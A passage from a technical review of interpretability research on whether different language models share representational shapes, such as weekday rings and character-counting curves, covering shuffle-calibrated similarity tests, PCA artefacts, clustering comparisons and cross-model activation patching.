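| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The Procrustes figures come from only 48 of the model pairs, because the rotation has to be refitted after every shuffle, which is slow. Comparing language models with video models showed a similar pattern.

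They conclude that most of the apparent global convergence came from width and depth. Their statement that calibrated CKA shows no systematic increase with model size is a little too strong for linear CKA, where the correlation is 0.45. But there were only 12 language models, and with 12 independent points a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level, so the data neither establish a remaining trend nor rule one out.

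After calibration, all 204 pairs of models were still more similar than chance at the 5% level, by both global and local measures. Most had p-values of about 0.002, the smallest possible with 500 shuffles. But the evidence that global similarity increases with capability largely disappeared.

This weakens the original claim less than it might seem to, because Huh and colleagues relied mainly on neighbour overlap, whose trend survived. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, chance overlap is only about 0.01. If the overlaps of different inputs were independent, its standard deviation would be about 0.001, so picking the highest overlap from a thousand layer pairs would raise the chance level by only about 0.003. Huh and colleagues found overlaps as high as 0.16.

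"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" leaves open whether an alignment score of 0.16 indicates strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences still to explain. The paper accepts that image and text representations may never fully converge, because images and text contain different information. In its experiments, more detailed captions increased the alignment. It also cautions that researchers' preference for human-like systems, and the hardware available to them, may push models towards similar designs.

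Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker hypothesis, that models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. The evidence about distances is less convincing than the evidence about neighbours, because it comes from CKA with a very narrow Gaussian kernel. As the swapped circle showed, a kernel that narrow may leave too little information to detect agreement. The narrow kernel gave raw scores near 1 but calibrated scores near 0, whereas agreement was significant with wider kernels.

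They add that calibration can show whether there is evidence of convergence but cannot prove it. Claims about shapes face a further difficulty, because neighbour overlap, the measure whose trend survived calibration, can be high even when the shapes differ. It was 0.86 between a circle of weekdays and a straight line. Neighbour overlap could therefore be higher among more capable models even if they are no more alike in whether their weekdays form a loop.

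### Searching over planes, prompts and methods

Researchers search over other things besides layers, such as planes of principal components. Seven centred weekday averages have six principal components, which form 15 planes in each model. Each pair of layers therefore has 225 pairs of planes to compare. Suppose two models place the days evenly around circles but in random order. The chance that the two orders agree, allowing for rotation and reflection, is 1/360. In 144 independent attempts, the chance of at least one match is 33%.

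A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by the number of attempts. A perfect match of weekdays has a p-value of 1/360, so its corrected p-value stays at or below 0.05 for at most 18 attempts. When the attempts are related, repeating the search in each shuffle can give a lower p-value than this correction does. If every layer has the days in the same order, a shuffle that breaks the match in one layer breaks it in all of them, so the p-value can remain 1/360 however many layers the researcher tries.

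Choosing planes by eye is a more serious problem. A researcher who picks the plane in each model where the days best follow calendar order has already made the two models alike. To account for this, the researcher has to shuffle the labels first and then search for the plane in which the shuffled labels best follow calendar order. Shuffling only after the plane is chosen leaves out the effect of the search. The search needs a numerical rule, since nobody can inspect 5,040 sets of plots consistently.

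The same applies to prompts. If the researcher tried five sentence templates and reported the clearest result, each shuffle has to include all five templates. Alignment methods are harder to combine because a CKA of 0.8 and a Procrustes similarity of 0.8 are not equivalent. The researcher can convert each method's score to a p-value, take the smallest, and compare it with the smallest p-value from each shuffle.

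Researchers also make unrecorded choices, such as dropping a template because its plot looked noisy. They cannot repeat these choices in a shuffle, but they can fix the whole procedure and apply it to a pair of models not used to develop it. Testing only new prompts on the original models would show that the result does not depend on the wording, but the chosen layers and planes could still suit those two models by chance.

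### What beating a shuffle does not show

A small p-value is grounds for rejecting the hypothesis that the two models are unrelated, but it does not show that they share a circle, because models can resemble each other in other ways. Suppose both models place the two weekend days at one point and the five weekdays at another. A shuffle then matches perfectly only if it pairs weekend days with weekend days, which happens in 1 of 21 pairings. The p-value is therefore 0.048, which is significant at the 5% level even though neither model has a circle.

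A smaller p-value is not better evidence of a circle either. If both models place the days evenly along a straight line from Monday to Sunday, only the correct pairing and its reverse fit perfectly, so the p-value is 1/2,520. That is one seventh of the smallest p-value two perfect circles can give. The horseshoe described earlier also gives 1/2,520.

Murphy and colleagues recommend running the analysis on both random data and shuffled data. Both are useful checks on a method, but neither preserves any relationship between the models. A test for a specific shape needs controls that preserve the models' general resemblance and remove only the shape.

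One control is a different set of concepts of the same size. If two models match as closely on seven metals as on seven weekdays, the weekday score reflects how well the models agree about words in general. Sets that have an order but no cycle, such as seven military ranks, test whether a closed loop is specific to cyclic concepts. To measure how nearly each set closes, researchers can divide the distance between the last item and the first by the average distance between neighbours. This ratio is 1 for a regular heptagon and 6 for seven evenly spaced points on a line. Researchers should use the same rule to choose the layer and components separately for every set. The weekdays must rank first against at least 19 control sets to reach a p-value of 0.05.

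Shuffling the rows preserves the covariance between coordinates, because it does not move the points, but it destroys the relationships between inputs, such as the similarity of the activations for 42 and 43 characters. Almost any two smooth curves of character counts will therefore align better than shuffled data. A stricter control compares model A with randomly generated curves that are as smooth as model B's. These should match model B's curve only in the average rate at which similarity falls as two counts move apart, since matching every inner product would reproduce its shape exactly.

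For the weekdays, the researcher can generate any number of random sets of seven points with the same covariance as model B's, so the p-value can fall below 1/360. The additional evidence comes from the even spacing of the days, not from their order.

Untrained networks show how much of a match comes from the architecture and the prompts. Gröger and colleagues passed the same random noise through pairs of unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width, but calibrated CKA stayed at 0. Real prompts, however, have structure that noise lacks. Sentences that share most of their words can have similar activations even when the weights are random, so the activations of two untrained language models might match far better than they would if the prompts were shuffled.

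A transformer that encodes token positions could trace a smooth counting curve before any training, because the number of characters on a line rises with the number of tokens. This is less of a concern for weekdays, because an untrained model gives each weekday an unrelated random vector, so the seven averages should be almost equidistant. If two trained models match no better than untrained versions of the same models, the match is not evidence that training produced the shape.

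### Waves that principal components draw in both models

The analysis itself can create similar pictures from models with little in common. Principal component analysis turns many kinds of smooth data into waves, and plotting one wave against another gives a circle or a curve. The mathematics is simplest for N inputs arranged in a cycle, when the inner product of two activations depends only on how many steps apart the inputs are. The table of inner products is then K_ij = f(i − j) for some function f. Because f is the same in both directions around the cycle, multiplying this table by a wave gives

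Σ_j f(i − j) cos(2πkj/N) = λ_k cos(2πki/N), where λ_k = Σ_d f(d) cos(2πkd/N).

Multiplying the wave by K only scales it by λ_k, so the wave is an eigenvector of K. The inputs' coordinates along the principal components are also eigenvectors of K, so they are waves whatever f is. Only the variances λ_k depend on f, and if similarity falls smoothly with distance, the slowest waves usually have the largest variance. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a similar connection between principal components and Fourier analysis for physical systems that look the same from every point of a lattice.

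The slowest pair of waves places the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, even if the days are nearly equidistant and neighbours are only slightly more similar than other days. In that case, the circle accounts for barely more than a third of the variance, because it occupies two of six almost equal dimensions. Two models could therefore both show the circle in their top components even though most of the variation among days lies elsewhere. This is another reason to report the circle's share of the variance in each model.

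Sequences with two ends also produce waves, but the first wave covers half a cycle instead of a full one. Suppose the average activation for each character count differs from the previous one by an independent random step. In a wide layer, these steps are nearly at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two counts is almost proportional to the number of steps between them. Any two such random walks therefore have nearly the same distances between counts. With 150 counts and a width of 768, their Procrustes similarity is above 0.99, far higher than for shuffled data.

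The first three principal components of a long random walk in many dimensions account for about 61%, 15% and 7% of its variance, and plotting them gives a smooth, twisting curve. The first six together account for about 91%. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, six components captured 95% of the variance of the counting curve, so low dimension and a twisted shape are weak evidence of a special structure. Deleting this subspace mainly damaged the prediction of newlines, which is much better evidence that the model uses it.

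Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem in recordings of brain activity. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss work by Maxwell Shinn on "phantom oscillations", waves that principal component analysis produces from data that do not oscillate. They warn that very different datasets can give similar components. They also cite evidence that jPCA, a technique for finding rotations in brain activity, can find rotations that do not exist, so changing the method does not necessarily help.

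Small shifts between otherwise identical responses also produce waves. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* considers neurons that all respond with the same bell-shaped signal z(t), but at slightly different times. If neuron i has strength aᵢ and a small time shift τᵢ, its response is approximately

aᵢz(t + τᵢ) ≈ aᵢz(t) + aᵢτᵢz′(t).

The derivative z′ is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other, so it resembles one cycle of a wave. The shifts therefore add a second, wave-like component to the bell-shaped one. Language model coordinates that respond to slightly different character counts would have the same effect.

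Some patterns are harder to explain as phantom oscillations, in which each component typically has its own frequency and the slowest waves explain the most variance. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) examined networks trained on nuclear physics data and plotted the vectors they had learned for different numbers of protons. The first two components separated even numbers of protons from odd ones. This split reverses at every step, so it is the fastest possible wave, and smoothness alone would not put it among the leading components. If two models shared a feature like this, it would be better evidence of a common structure than a pair of matching smooth curves.

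## Replications of specific shapes in language models

Researchers have looked for the weekday circle and the counting curve in many language models, but they have usually described each model's shape separately instead of aligning the models. When researchers have carried activations from one model to another, they have transferred facts and behaviours, not circles or curves. The evidence that a shape recurs therefore comes from different experiments than the evidence that models share a usable geometry.

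### Weekdays and months

Gupta and colleagues looked for the ring of weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. For every ring they fitted, they confirmed that the shortest closed route through the average activations for the seven days visits them in calendar order. A random arrangement of seven points passes this test with probability 1/360. They measured distances in the full activation space, so the result does not depend on the choice of plane.

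This is good evidence that the three models put the days in the same cyclic order. It does not show that the arrangement is round or even closed, because the shortest route through seven days arranged in a horseshoe would also visit them in calendar order. Gupta and colleagues fitted no map between the models, so the result also does not show whether the gaps between days are similar in all three.

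The ring is much less tidy in ordinary sentences than in averages. Gupta and colleagues took excerpts of 16 tokens ending in a weekday from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, and projected Llama's activations onto the plane of the ring. They fitted the plane on 16,879 excerpts and examined 32,799 others. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from that day's average, while the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. By these figures, the day of the week accounts for about 70% of the variance in the plane.

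To find the source of the scatter, they replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days, then subtracted the mean of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, so most of it had arisen because the preceding words shifted all seven days in the same way. With that shift removed, the day accounts for about 95% of the variance in the plane.

Such shifts could distort a comparison based on single sentences. If the same sentence shifts the days in related ways in two models, the alignment score rises even if the models arrange the days differently, and if the shifts are unrelated, the score falls even if both models have the ring. Using all seven days in every sentence and subtracting each sentence's mean avoids both problems. The choice of token also matters, because in Llama the ring shrinks to roughly a tenth of its radius at later tokens. A researcher who read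 one model at the weekday and another at the end of the sentence might wrongly conclude that the second had no ring.

Gupta and colleagues also tested how the models respond to points between the days. They moved the layer-2 activation around the ring at constant speed and measured the resulting change at the end of the sentence, seven eighths of the way through the layers. In Llama, the change was small near each day and large between days, which suggests seven separate states. Small movements along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect between the days as at the days in Llama, 6.7 times as much in Mistral and 1.3 times as much in GPT-2 XL. Movements in other directions produced a weaker version of this pattern in Llama and Mistral, but not in GPT-2 XL.

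Another experiment tested whether Llama uses the arcs between days to represent the time of day. The researchers gave it prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the weekday activation halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance off the ring, along the direction that separates late times from early ones, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

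The published evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "the ring replicates". Three models have seven states in calendar order, and in two of them a region of low sensitivity surrounds each state in every direction tested. The tests of natural text and clock times cover only Llama, and Gupta and colleagues caution that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the activations a model normally produces.

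Months need more careful prompts, because "May" is also a verb. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that when the prompt made it clear that "May" meant the month, the months became more circular as the activations passed through the layers. A comparison that used early layers, or month names without context, could therefore be based on a distorted circle when a later layer of the same model has a better one.

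### Counting curves

Anthropic found the curve of character counts in a commercial model whose weights are not public. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for it in open models. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents into lines of 150 characters and labelled each token with the number of characters since the last newline. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe to predict this number from the activation. At the layer where the probe worked best, they averaged the activations for each count and computed the principal components of the averages.

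| Model | Best layer | Probe R² | Variance in first three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

Neither measure tests for a twisting curve. The probe fits a direction along which the activation rises steadily with the count, so a straight line would give a perfect R². A straight line would also put all the variance of the averages in one component. The two measures can disagree, as they do for Gemma-3-4B, because averaging removes the differences among tokens with the same count. The averages may form a clean curve even though the count is hard to read from any single token.

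T-Tech also measured how the averages turn around the centre in the plane of the first two components. A straight-line fit of angle against count gave one full turn per 154 to 155 characters in Llama, Qwen and Gemma-2, and per 177 in GPT-2. T-Tech notes that the figures for the first three models match the line length. But the same calculation gives about 170 for a horseshoe of the kind described earlier, with equal axes, so the fitted period may show only that the curve goes around about once over the counts plotted. If wrapping the text at 80 characters reduced the period to about 80, the range of counts would explain it.

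The curve turned anticlockwise in Llama and Qwen but clockwise in Gemma-2 and GPT-2, and T-Tech concludes that the direction depends on the model. But the sign of a principal component is arbitrary, and flipping it reverses the direction of the turn. How consistently the curve turns is more informative. In Llama, 99% of steps from one count to the next turned the same way, compared with 80% in Gemma-2 and 58% in GPT-2, which is close to a random mix.

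The models' line-break predictions give some support for a link between shape and function. GPT-2 models of all sizes put the newline in the right place only 12% to 20% of the time, and the GPT-2 model in the table has the weakest curve. Gemma-2-9B was right 78% of the time. But Pythia-160m was right only 36% of the time, compared with 64% for Pythia-410m, even though its probe R² is slightly higher. All the Gemma-3 models tested were right at least 64% of the time, including the 4B version, which has a low R². A readable count is evidently not enough to predict newlines, since a model also needs the line's width and the length of the next word.

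T-Tech's results support the claim that several families of models contain a smooth, ordered curve of counts. They do not show that the counts lie at corresponding positions across models, because T-Tech did not align the models. Each model has one average per count, so the averages can be paired by count and a researcher could apply Procrustes to them directly, using equally smooth random curves and untrained models as controls.

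Other ordered quantities do not always produce such curves. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar studied bracket depth, indentation, position in a table and the size of numbers in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. They found one-dimensional curves when the model could compute the quantity locally from the token's identity. The representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape when the model had to combine information across positions or extract meaning. This distinction does not explain the counting curve, because a model has to add up token lengths across positions to count characters.

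Bassi and Tomar also found differences in how the models transform these shapes. For indentation, Qwen3-4B twisted the representation 4 to 10 times as strongly as the Gemma models did. They confirmed that the subspaces carry information relevant to each task by replacing activations, but only within individual models. Their study is evidence that a similar kind of shape recurs across models for some tasks, but also that models with similar curves can process them differently.

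### Clusters of concepts across families and training stages

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) used an algorithm to find groups of similar activations in each model, then compared the groupings. This approach doesn't require knowing in advance which shapes to look for. The researchers used UMAP, which reduces dimensions and is designed to keep neighbours together, to map 100,000 token activations to 50 dimensions. A clustering algorithm then found dense regions, which the researchers treat as curved "concept manifolds", and gave each token i a degree of membership P_ic in each cluster c. It left tokens outside the dense regions unassigned.

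The clusters in two models need not correspond, so the researchers compared pairs of tokens. Within each model, the similarity of tokens i and j is

s_ij = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P_ic − P_jc|.

It is 1 if the tokens have identical memberships and 0 if they belong fully to different clusters. The concept-based alignment score (CBA) is then

CBA = 1 − the average of |s_ij(A) − s_ij(B)| over all pairs of tokens.

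The score compares cluster memberships, so it does not depend on how either model orients its coordinates, but it contains no information about the shape of a cluster. If two models each put all seven weekdays in one cluster, their memberships agree whether the days form a circle, a line or a random cloud within it. The score can therefore support a claim that two models group the same inputs together, but not that a circle or a curve replicates.

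CBA can also be high by chance. Specht and colleagues report that the algorithm assigned a median of 45% of tokens to clusters. Suppose two models each assign 45% of tokens, with full membership, and divide them among many small clusters. Two unassigned tokens have a similarity of 1, an assigned and an unassigned token have 0.5, and two tokens from different clusters have 0. If the two groupings are unrelated, CBA still averages about 0.63. The actual memberships are graded, so the true baseline will differ, but a shuffled comparison would measure it. The researchers used shuffled sentence pairs in a separate test of English and Mandarin, and found that GPT-2 shared almost no clusters between the languages.

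Layers at similar relative depths agreed clearly across Qwen3-4B, 8B and 32B. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B agreed much less, although a faint version of the same pattern remained. Specht and colleagues present these comparisons as heat maps and give no average score for the drop in agreement.

The method may explain part of this weak cross-family result. Llama and Qwen split text into different tokens, so the researchers had to average the memberships of several tokens in one model to match a single token in the other, which can itself change the similarities. They compared 1,024 matched tokens per model, and any difference in how many tokens each model leaves unassigned would also lower the score. The result is evidence that the two families group tokens differently, but it does not rule out a shared circle of weekdays.

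The same study compared training stages of Tulu 3, a family of models that the research institute AI2 built from Llama-3.1-8B. AI2 released a version after each of three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, optimisation for human preferences, and reinforcement learning. CBA stayed above 0.8 across stages at most layers, and was about 0.85 between the last two. The largest change came in the first stage. All these models started from the same weights, so their agreement shows that the groupings persist through further training, but it is not evidence that independent training runs would produce them.

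### Moving activations between models

In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation during a model's computation and measures the effect on the output. If the new activation comes from another model, the experiment tests whether an alignment preserves information in a form that the receiving model can use. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (Zhou, Salhan and colleagues, 2026) did this with Goldfish models, small transformers each trained on separate text in a single language. The nine main models have 125 million parameters, 12 layers and a width of 768.

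The similarity measurements used translated sentences and came before any patching. Linear CKA averaged 0.78 in the last layer across 36 pairs of languages, and 0.17 when the sentences were shuffled. Five larger models of about a billion parameters, from different research groups, averaged 0.71, and 0.18 with shuffled sentences. The shuffled scores make it unlikely that the models' width alone explains the match.

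Zhou and colleagues then fitted a Procrustes rotation at each layer for each pair of models, using four fifths of about 5,000 translated sentences. In the last layer, the rotated activation of a held-out sentence was closest to that of its correct translation 88.7% of the time. An affine map had a smaller squared error (0.44 compared with 0.69) but matched only 81.4% of sentences correctly. They suggest that the rotation did better because it preserves the angles the search depends on. These results support the idea that the models arrange sentences similarly, though a search for the closest match can succeed despite considerable distortion.

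The patching experiment used the same rotations for a different task:

1. The English model reads "The capital of France is", and the researchers save its activations at the word "France".
2. They rotate the activation from each layer with the map for that layer.
3. The German model reads a similar German prompt about another country, such as Italy. The researchers replace its activations at the country's name with the rotated ones, from a chosen layer to the last.
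4. They check whether the German model now gives "Paris" a higher probability than it did before the change.

Rotated English activations raised the probability of the new country's capital in 85% of the 870 pairs formed from 30 countries. Patching in the German model's own activations for the new country raised it in 98%, which gives a ceiling for any map. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the English activations succeeded about half the time, and unrotated English activations did worse. Across five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the rotation succeeded in 66% to 85% of pairs.

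Zhou and colleagues write that the patch "flips the prediction", but their measure requires only that the answer become more probable, not that it become the most probable. They also chose the starting layer separately for each language to get the best results. In a further test with the starting layer fixed at 2, the English-to-German rate was 79.7%, still far above the 48.5% for random vectors.

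A patch could also make capitals in general more probable. This happened with the affine map, which often raised the probability of the original country's capital more than that of the new country's, so the researchers left the map out of their main results. Measuring the probability of a third country's capital would show how specific the rotation's effect is. Another useful control would be a rotation fitted to shuffled translations, which would match the two models' variances without matching meanings.

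Even with these gaps, the result is stronger evidence than a fit score. The researchers fitted the rotation to whole sentences and used it on single words in a different task, so overfitting to the original points cannot explain its success. For the patch to work, the German model's later layers also had to respond correctly to the transferred activation. A fit score can be high because of a large component that the model never uses, whereas a patch tests the parts that affect the output. The result therefore supports the claim that corresponding activations have similar functions in the two models.

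But a patch can succeed even when the two models arrange the weekdays in different shapes. Suppose the weekdays form a regular heptagon in model A and the same heptagon stretched to twice its length in one direction in model B, and a rotation aligns the two as closely as possible. Measured as a direction from the centre, each day in A is then at most 19.5° from the same day in B and at least 31.9° from any other day in B. If B's later layers respond to the day nearest in direction, every patch gives the right answer even though B's arrangement is not round. The low sensitivity that Gupta and colleagues found around each weekday would make a model even more tolerant of such mismatches.

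A patch also transfers a whole activation, most of which may be unrelated to the shape. To test the circle itself, a researcher could transfer only the component in the circle's plane and leave everything else in the receiving model unchanged. If this worked for all seven days, it would show that B's later layers can use A's arrangement. Measuring each day's position after the map is applied would show whether the arrangements match.

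Zhou and colleagues patched only models of the same width, but Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, transferred steering vectors between models of different widths. They first compared the vectors that models store for individual tokens, using a form of RSA. They computed a table of cosine similarities for 20,000 tokens in each model, then correlated the tables. Correlations were high within the GPT-2 family and low within Gemma 2.

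The larger Llama 3 models have separate input vectors, which represent the tokens they receive, and output vectors, which they use to score possible next tokens. The output vectors agreed closely with those of the smaller models, but the input vectors did not.

Lee and colleagues transferred steering vectors between models by fitting an unrestricted linear map from one model's output vectors to the other's, using 100,000 tokens, and applying that map to the steering vectors. They moved vectors for behaviours such as refusal and flattery from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion. In most cases, changing the strength of a transferred vector affected the larger model's answers in much the same way as changing the strength of its own vector. Vectors that reduce toxic text also worked across GPT-2 models of different sizes. McCann had not tested such a transfer between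 Pythia models trained from different seeds.

These results provide little evidence about whether a circle or a curve has the same proportions in both models, because the map can stretch and shear, and each steering vector is a single direction. The transfer also has a simple explanation when the vector makes certain words more likely, because output vectors determine how an activation affects the probability of each word. Models in the same family share a tokenizer and probably much of their training data, so the results do not show that the method would work between families.

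Experiments across model families have been less successful. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B and FLAN-T5-base. The models were more similar to each other than randomly initialised ones were. For pairs among the first three, which all generate text in the same way, a trained projection network found the right activation in the other model 45% to 50% of the time, well above chance. But inserting projected activations during text generation did not work across all the architectures, and the paper concludes that such transfer is "architecture-dependent rather than universal".

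A failed transfer is evidence against assuming that any two language models can exchange activations. It is weaker evidence against shared shapes, because a transfer can fail even when both models have the same shape. The projection may lose a small component that the receiving model needs, or the researcher may insert the activation at the wrong layer. The shape may also have a different orientation relative to the rest of the activations in each model.

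### Shapes that follow from word statistics

Karkada and colleagues offer an explanation for recurring shapes that does not require the models to share a mechanism. They start from how often pairs of words appear near each other in text. For words i and j, let P_ij be the probability of finding them together, and let P_i and P_j be the probabilities of the individual words. The quantity

M_ij ≈ log(P_ij / (P_i P_j))

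is positive when the words occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. Word-embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector, learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. With enough dimensions, the inner product of two words' vectors is approximately M_ij.

For months, M_ij depends mainly on how far apart the two months are in the year. For example, January and February have about the same relation as June and July. The principal components must therefore be waves, by the earlier argument about cyclic inputs. The slowest pair of waves puts the months on a circle in calendar order. A sequence with two ends, such as historical years, gives an open curve instead, and the faster waves add ripples to it.

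The theory also predicts how much variance each component has. Karkada and colleagues found that M_ij for months and years falls off roughly exponentially with separation. If σ is the distance over which it falls and k_n is the frequency of the nth wave, the variance along that wave is proportional to

1 / (1 + σ²k_n²).

For a long open sequence with a large σ, the components account for the same shares of the variance as the components of a random walk in many dimensions. A similarity that declines steadily with separation is therefore enough to produce a smooth, rippled curve.

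Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and with activations from language models, and found close agreement for months and years. The proofs apply only to word embeddings. Language models also use context, as the example of "May" shows, so the theory does not yet fully explain why their activations match the predictions.

Another experiment removed all information about which months occur together from the Wikipedia table. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, from a vocabulary of 25,000 words, still placed the months (leaving out May) in a circle in the right order. The months get their positions from many seasonal words. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding back a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but adding number words was not.

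This explanation makes a recurring circle weaker evidence of a recurring mechanism. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all learn from large collections of web text, in which the months and seasonal words have similar statistics. Finding the circle in each model may partly reflect those shared statistics. The same may also be true of models trained on different languages, because German texts also mention skiing more often near December. Zhou and colleagues kept the languages separate, but the texts still described the same world.

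The explanation applies less directly to the counting curve. Text normally has no word for "42 characters since the last newline", so the model has to compute the count before it can represent similar counts with similar activations. The symmetry argument may still explain the curve's ripples, but word co-occurrence alone cannot explain how the model computes the count.

Researchers could use the text's pairwise statistics to predict the positions of the months, then subtract the prediction from each model's measured positions. If the remaining deviations also matched across models, the models would share more than these statistics predict. Training different architectures on the same text, and the same architecture on texts with different statistics, would help separate the text's influence from the architecture's. Neither experiment would show how a model uses the circle, if at all. Word2vec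 has a circle of months but no layers that could use it to calculate which month comes six months after August.
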